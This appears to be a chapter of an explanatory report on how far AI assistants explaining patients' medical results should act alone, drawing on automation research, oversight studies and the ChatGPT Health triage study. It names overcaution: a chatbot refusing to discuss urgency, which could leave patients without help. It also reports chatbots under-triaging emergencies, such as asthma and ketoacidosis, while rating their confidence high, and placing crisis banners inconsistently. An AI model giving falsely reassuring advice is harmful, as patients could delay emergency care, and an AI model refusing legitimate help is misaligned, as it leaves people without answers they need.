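Two sets of guidance go further than the law in some respects. In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multi-modal models, which include the models behind today's chatbots. It recommends that governments require independent post-release audits of models that many people use for health. Auditors would publish their results separately for groups such as older or disabled people. The audits would provide the error rates in real use that are now missing for patients' chatbots. But WHO cannot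 make governments require the audits.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. They recommend that health organisations make named people responsible for AI, tell patients when it directly affects their care, and keep monitoring tools after launch. They also encourage hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially, so that others can learn of them. If Emmie left a follow-up scan out of an explanation at one hospital, other hospitals using it could then check their own logs.

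This guidance is voluntary too, and hospitals don't lose accreditation for ignoring it. It could still matter in a lawsuit, because US courts often let patients use professional guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done. It gives the woman little help against the maker of a consumer chatbot, since the Joint Commission wrote it for health care organisations.

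## Where automation should stop

Law and voluntary guidance leave hospitals and AI companies largely free to choose which tasks an AI system does by itself. Few people would object if software explained the word "nodule" to the woman without a doctor's approval, but it's much less clear whether it should also tell her how soon to see someone. Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models existed, and much of what they learned applies here.

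### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation. They were studying underwater robots, whose operators sit far away and often see little in murky water. At the lowest level a person makes every decision, and at the highest the computer decides, acts and chooses whether to tell anyone. Five of the levels look like this for the nodule report:

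| Level | What the computer does | With the nodule report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves every decision to the person | Dr. Lee writes the explanation herself |
| 5 | Carries out its choice if the person approves | The software sends its draft when Dr. Lee clicks "send" |
| 6 | Gives the person time to stop it | The software sends the draft at noon unless Dr. Lee cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | The assistant explains the report at once, and Dr. Lee gets a copy |
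| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | The assistant explains the report, and Dr. Lee can look up the chat |

A hospital therefore has options besides reviewing everything in advance or reviewing nothing. At level 7, the woman would get her explanation on Friday and Dr. Lee could correct it on Monday. Emmie goes beyond level 8 for Dr. Lee, who can't read the chat even if she asks.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore assigns a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For the woman with the nodule, software could find her old scan, compare the two measurements, decide whether she needs the next scan sooner, and book it. A hospital could fully automate the search for the old scan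 and still leave the decision to Dr. Lee. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend roughly this approach where mistakes could do serious harm, provided that the software gathers and analyses information reliably.

One way to evaluate automation is to look first at how it affects the people who work with it, including their workload, situational awareness and skills, and second at how reliable the software is and how much harm a wrong decision could do. That order makes sense for pilots, who are trained to take over. It should probably be reversed for a patient alone with a chatbot, since she can't take over the medical part.

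### Why people make poor supervisors

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are bad at supervising work they no longer do. A factory automates a job because the machine does it better than the worker, then asks the worker to check the machine. The worker loses practice but must take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge also cites research in which people's attention slipped after about half an hour of watching a display where little happened.

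The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning an active controller into a passive monitor is especially problematic if society still holds that person responsible. A doctor who approves AI drafts under her own name is in a similar position. She may also get worse at reviewing them, because she no longer writes explanations herself and so gets less practice at noticing what a patient might misunderstand.

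A design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, offers a partial remedy. It requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks, however automated the system is. A hospital could apply this by having clinicians write one in twenty explanations from scratch, which would also give it human-written explanations to compare with the AI's.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

Requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make things worse if the person can't do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, and that the requirement makes it easier to introduce a faulty system and to blame the employee who used it. Green wants agencies to show first that an algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works. In a hospital,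 that would mean testing whether doctors catch planted errors before relying on their approval, a test that the physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts would have failed.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) objects that lawmakers often require a person in an automated process without deciding what that person should do. It lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, treating people with dignity and taking responsibility. Each role has different requirements. If Dr. Lee is there to correct errors, she needs the CT report and time to read it. If she is there so that the patient doesn't hear bad news from a machine, she needs a phone and a free half hour. If she is there only to take the blame, she needs none of these things, and the patient gains little from her involvement.

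Adding a person, even a capable one, can make a good AI system perform worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

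The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required choosing between options. Human-AI pairs tended to do better at creating things such as text, although only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. So Dr. Lee and the AI might combine their strengths if she rewrites its draft, but might not if she only judges whether a finished draft is correct. These experiments mostly used older AI systems and didn't cover explanations of medical records. But if a future model becomes better than doctors at checking explanations, a hospital might help patients more by asking doctors to phone them about abnormal results than by asking doctors to approve every text.

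### A ladder of tasks

The nodule report creates at least seven tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, a hospital has to consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, whether the patient would notice, what information the AI might lack, and what she would lose by waiting for a person.

| Task | Worst likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | Would she notice? | What the AI may not know | Cost of waiting until Monday |
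|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a term | Confusion or a fright | Yes | Yes, if she looks the word up | Very little | Needless worry |
| Restate a finding | She doesn't learn about the second scan | Yes, before the scan is due | Yes, with the report beside it | Very little | She may misread the report herself |
| Compare with earlier results | A growing spot passes for a stable one | Not always | Only with both reports | Scans at other hospitals | Usually small |
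| Say what it may mean | False reassurance or needless fear | Partly | Hardly | Smoking, family history, symptoms | A weekend of worry |
| Judge urgency | She stays at home during an emergency | Not always | No | Symptoms she hasn't mentioned | Possibly her life |
| Advise on treatment | She stops a drug she needs | Not always | No | Other drugs, her doctor's plans | Small, unless she runs out of medicine |
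| Break bad news | She learns alone that she has cancer | No | The text may contain no error | Who is with her, what she already suspects | Days of not knowing |

For each task, the hospital can then write an escalation rule that defines when the system must stop answering and pass the patient to a person. The rules below are suggestions that follow from the table, and a hospital would have to test them.

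An assistant can define terms and restate findings by itself if it shows the report next to its text. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post from the American Academy of Family Physicians, likewise describes chatbots as useful for summarising test results and preparing questions for a visit, but weak at triage. When an assistant restates findings, the main danger is that it omits a recommendation.

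If the explanation contradicts the report or leaves out a recommendation, the system should show the original sentence instead and send the text to a clinician.

Comparing results requires judgement. If the woman's old scan showed a 5 mm spot, the extra millimetre could be measurement error, and guidelines on lung nodules generally count only a change of at least 2 mm as growth. A spot that grows from 6 to 8 mm has more than doubled in volume, although the numbers look similar to a layperson.

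When an AI compares two results from the same test, it should show both with their dates. It should not call a result stable, better or worse unless a clinician has done so in the record. If the difference exceeds the limit for that test, the AI should send the results to the care team.

The limit for each test is there because two blood tests almost never give exactly the same values. Without it, the care team would get a message about nearly every patient with a chronic illness.

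When the woman asks what the nodule may mean, the assistant can give her the cancer risk from the hospital's guideline, but it shouldn't estimate her own risk from what she mentions. She could probably wait until Monday for a personal answer, because the general figure gives her most of the reassurance the facts allow.

The AI should give the guideline's general figure. If the patient asks about her own risk or mentions something that changes it, the AI should forward the question to a clinician and tell her when to expect an answer.

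### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care, is the first task on the ladder where one wrong sentence could kill the patient. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well ChatGPT Health triages two days after OpenAI announced it in January 2026. The study log lists the model behind the feature as a GPT-5-mini model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

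*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 short case descriptions written by clinicians. They covered 30 cases, each described once with laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings and once without. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. The researchers varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to care, and whether a remark played the symptoms down. They tested all 16 combinations for each description, which gave 960 responses.

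The prompt for the version with test results was close to what a portal user might write. It stated that the results had just appeared in the patient's portal, and asked what they might mean and how urgently to act. ChatGPT Health had to answer with a short plain-language explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters for urgency. Half of the vignettes had one correct letter:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
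|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported figure of 52% comes from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis. After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses about these conditions. Across all six conditions, its advice wasn't urgent enough in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often it misses real emergencies, because both depend on which conditions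 the researchers picked.

All five mistakes about ketoacidosis occurred when the chatbot had laboratory values, perhaps because some of the values looked reassuring. In one of them, it correctly identified the pattern as fitting early or mild ketoacidosis but misjudged the urgency, choosing "within 24 to 48 hours". A model that scores well on explanations may therefore still triage badly.

Remarks that played symptoms down also affected the advice in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency. The share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, and most shifts were towards less urgent care. Neither these remarks nor race or gender had a significant effect in emergencies and other urgent cases with one correct answer. A patient who adds "my husband thinks it's nothing" could therefore get different advice in a borderline case.

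In a separate test of seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, who called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The published counts look more like inconsistency, since the banner appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had thought of a method and in 20% of the others. For one patient, it appeared all 16 times without laboratory values and never when the researchers added them. A medical record in the conversation may therefore stop the system from flagging a danger unrelated to the record.

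### OpenAI's reply and the retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it built the tool for longer conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that it keeps updating the model. The objection is fair because the prompt required the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. But the researchers had no data on real conversations, and OpenAI would be best placed to supply them.

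The journal's reviewers had similar doubts, according to the peer-review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. One didn't think real patients would write such prompts and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. The same reviewer pointed out that 960 responses sound like more evidence than they are, because the variations hardly changed the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their complete, well-organised cases were probably easier than real messages, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better on real ones.

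Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested this with the same 60 vignettes and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version of their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had concluded that natural conversation fixes triage failures, but they withdrew this general claim after the new test. The table shows how often the models' advice was not urgent enough for the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis.

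| Form of the question and answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer rules, free answer | 35% |
| A patient's own style, free answer | 50% |
| A patient's own style, answer as a letter | 21% |

The models' free-text answers were better than the 50% figure suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, they typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or she couldn't check them. Two AI judges had to convert this advice into a multiple-choice letter, and they often chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who read two of the answers about these emergencies considered both safe and appropriate, and doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the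 emergency department at once.

The 52% figure is weak evidence that chatbots miss half of all emergencies. The retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is reliable either, because it tested the underlying types of model, not the product itself, and relied on only one physician. All six models have newer successors, and no retest of the health feature itself appears to be public. The asthma attack without test results remained difficult in every format, which suggests that models handle an emergency less well while it is still developing.

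A model's own confidence won't identify these cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses that under-triaged an emergency, and the chatbots had rated their confidence as high in every one. A rule such as "ask a nurse if the AI is unsure" would have caught none of them. The rule has to depend on what the patient writes, and it should be stricter in one direction:

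The AI should never advise a patient to wait longer than her clinician or the report recommends. If she mentions a symptom on the list of danger signs, the AI should stop explaining the report, show her the emergency number and connect her to a nurse.

Under this rule, the assistant could tell the woman to seek help sooner if she coughs up blood, but it couldn't let her postpone the second scan. The rule would also cause more false alarms. ChatGPT Health already told 65% of people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, and each unnecessary visit takes an appointment from someone else. If the rule caught 10 more emergencies among 10,000 patients and caused 500 unnecessary calls, nurses would take 50 unnecessary calls for each additional emergency caught. That is probably worth it if each false alarm leads to a ten-minute call, but less clearly so if it leads to a night in a crowded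 emergency department.

### Treatment and bad news

Advice on treatment depends on facts that a scan report doesn't contain. Suppose the woman takes a blood thinner and asks whether to stop it before a biopsy. Stopping could cause a stroke and continuing could cause bleeding, and the right answer depends on why she takes the drug. An assistant can safely repeat an instruction from her own doctor if it is current, so the text should show when the doctor gave it.

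> Repeat treatment instructions from the record, with their date. Pass on any question about starting, stopping or changing a treatment.

With bad news, even an accurate explanation may do harm. Suppose the second scan shows growth, a surgeon takes a sample, and on another Friday evening the portal releases a pathology report with a diagnosis of adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer. A plain-language AI explanation would leave the patient in no doubt that she has cancer before anyone at the hospital has spoken to her.

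Steitz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results Through an Online Patient Portal*, surveyed 8,139 people who had looked up results at four US academic medical centres. About 96% preferred to get results immediately, even if their clinician hadn't seen them yet, and the share was nearly the same among people with abnormal results. Among people who read their results before hearing from a clinician, 16.5% of those with abnormal results reported more worry afterwards, compared with 5% of those with normal results.

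The survey makes it hard to justify delaying results for everyone. But fewer than one in five of those invited took part, and all of them already used the portal. Most abnormal results aren't cancer, so the overall figure could hide a minority who badly regretted reading their results alone.

Doctors often learn to break bad news with SPIKES, a six-step method. They arrange a private setting, ask what the patient already knows and how much she wants to hear, tell her the news, respond to her feelings, and discuss what happens next. A phone notification delivers the news without the other steps. An AI assistant could ask the same questions in writing, but it couldn't notice that she had stopped reading, and it could promise her a surgeon's appointment on a particular day only if the hospital had authorized it to.

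A hospital can ask patients in advance how they want to receive their results. When taking the sample, the surgeon could ask, "If this is cancer, do you want to read it as soon as it's ready, or hear it from me first?" US information-blocking rules generally don't let a provider hold back a result merely because it could upset the patient, but they do allow a delay the patient requests. Some states require a delay for certain results. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has required providers to wait until the third day before releasing certain sensitive results online, including reports likely to show cancer.

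The AI needs its own rule, because patients can still read the report if it won't explain it. A patient who has already read "adenocarcinoma" will probably look the word up elsewhere if the AI refuses to discuss it.

The AI should not announce or explain a result on the sensitive list unless the patient asks. If she has opened the result and asks about it, the AI should define the terms, restate the findings, offer her an immediate call with a clinician, and alert her doctor.

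This rule works only if software recognises sensitive results before it sends a notification. A keyword list would catch "adenocarcinoma" but might miss a report that describes a mass and recommends urgent referral. The doctor who orders the test often knows what it might show, so she could mark the result as sensitive in advance.

### Lines that developers and regulators have drawn

Three existing systems stop at quite different points.

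| | Emmie at Sutter Health | Google's AMIE with guardrails | Utah's prescription pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does alone | Summarises the chart and gives general health information | Interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan | Renews some existing prescriptions |
| Where it must stop | Diagnosis and personalised advice | Any individual medical advice before approval | New drugs, controlled drugs and doubtful cases |
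| What a clinician does | Doesn't see the chat | Edits and approves every plan | Reviews the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs |

Emmie's limits match the lower part of the ladder, but its weak point is escalation. According to Sutter Health, it may suggest that the patient make an appointment, but it can't schedule one or message the care team. If she asks a question that Emmie may not answer, it stops without passing her to anyone, so it meets only half of the definition of an escalation rule.

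Google's researchers tested a stricter division of labour in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Their Gemini-based version of AMIE questioned patients by text chat and had instructions not to give individual advice. It then wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a draft message for a primary care physician to edit and approve. In 60 invented cases with actors as patients, it did better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who worked under the same restrictions. Physicians also spent less time supervising it than physicians in earlier research had spent on whole consultations.

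The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they don't normally interview patients by chat without being allowed to advise them, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably understates their ability. In this arrangement, the AI gathers the information and a doctor makes the final decision, much as Parasuraman and colleagues would advise. But the doctor sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own, so automation bias remains a risk. The patient also has to wait for the doctor, which makes the arrangement less useful outside office hours.

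Utah went furthest when, in January 2026, it let Doctronic, a start-up, use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. The pilot falls under a state programme that relaxes some rules for trials of AI. Patients must already have a prescription, and opioids and other controlled drugs are excluded. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that group by itself and refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

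A renewal is narrower than the treatment advice covered by the earlier rule, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose, and a pharmacist still sees the prescription. Waiting can also harm a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets. The main danger is a change that the AI doesn't know about, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys. A new question about the same drug, such as whether to halve the dose because of dizziness, should still go to a clinician.

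The 250 checks per group don't prove much about rare errors. Even if physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 3.6% if they noticed only a third of the errors. Utah could reduce this uncertainty by having physicians keep checking a random sample after the AI starts working alone.

### When nobody is there to take over

Escalation rules work only if a person is available. About 70% of health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places far from a hospital, according to OpenAI figures in Digital Health Insights. For many of these users, "ask your doctor" means waiting for days, paying a bill they can't afford or getting no answer. Nadkarni, whose team found the triage errors, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. Mount Sinai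 doesn't advise people to stop using AI health tools.

Suppose the woman has lost her insurance and has no regular doctor. A chatbot that refuses to discuss urgency leaves her to decide alone, and she might do worse than the chatbot. If, to use invented numbers, people in her position misjudge urgency 30% of the time alone and 15% of the time with AI, a rule against AI discussing urgency would double their mistakes. The evidence so far is less favourable to AI. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the 2024 models gave ordinary users no advantage.

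Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care at Imperial College London, takes the stricter view that AI triage tools aren't yet reliable enough to guide decisions about urgent care and may falsely reassure people, as Pulse reports in *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. But the British government plans to add an AI feature for non-urgent questions to the NHS App by 2028. Patients will have to judge whether their question is non-urgent before they use it, so the feature will need to recognise emergencies even if it isn't intended for them.

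A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to connect the patient to a nurse and stop if one is on duty, and otherwise to continue with more caution. It could then ask about danger signs one at a time, recommend the earlier of two reasonable times to seek care, and name an open service, such as a free nurse line or an emergency number. It should still not tell the patient to stop a drug or ignore a recommended scan, because it is usually safer to postpone those decisions than to correct them later.

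The exception should be narrower for hospitals than for consumer chatbots, since a hospital can often arrange for someone to be there. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 AI explanations a year and, under its rules, refers 2% of the patients to a nurse. Those 2,000 calls, five or six a day, would take 333 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing every explanation for one minute would take 1,667 hours, five times as long. A small hospital couldn't pay a nurse to work overnight for a few calls, but several hospitals could share one line.

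Without a limit on what AI may decide, a shortage of clinicians can become a permanent excuse for automation. A health system that lets AI judge urgency because it has no night nurse may see no reason to hire one, while patients with money or good insurance would still reach a person. The hospital should count how many patients its assistant refers to staff, how many of them speak to someone, and how long they wait. If the assistant refers 2,000 people a year and only 900 reach a nurse, the other 1,100 have in effect been turned away.
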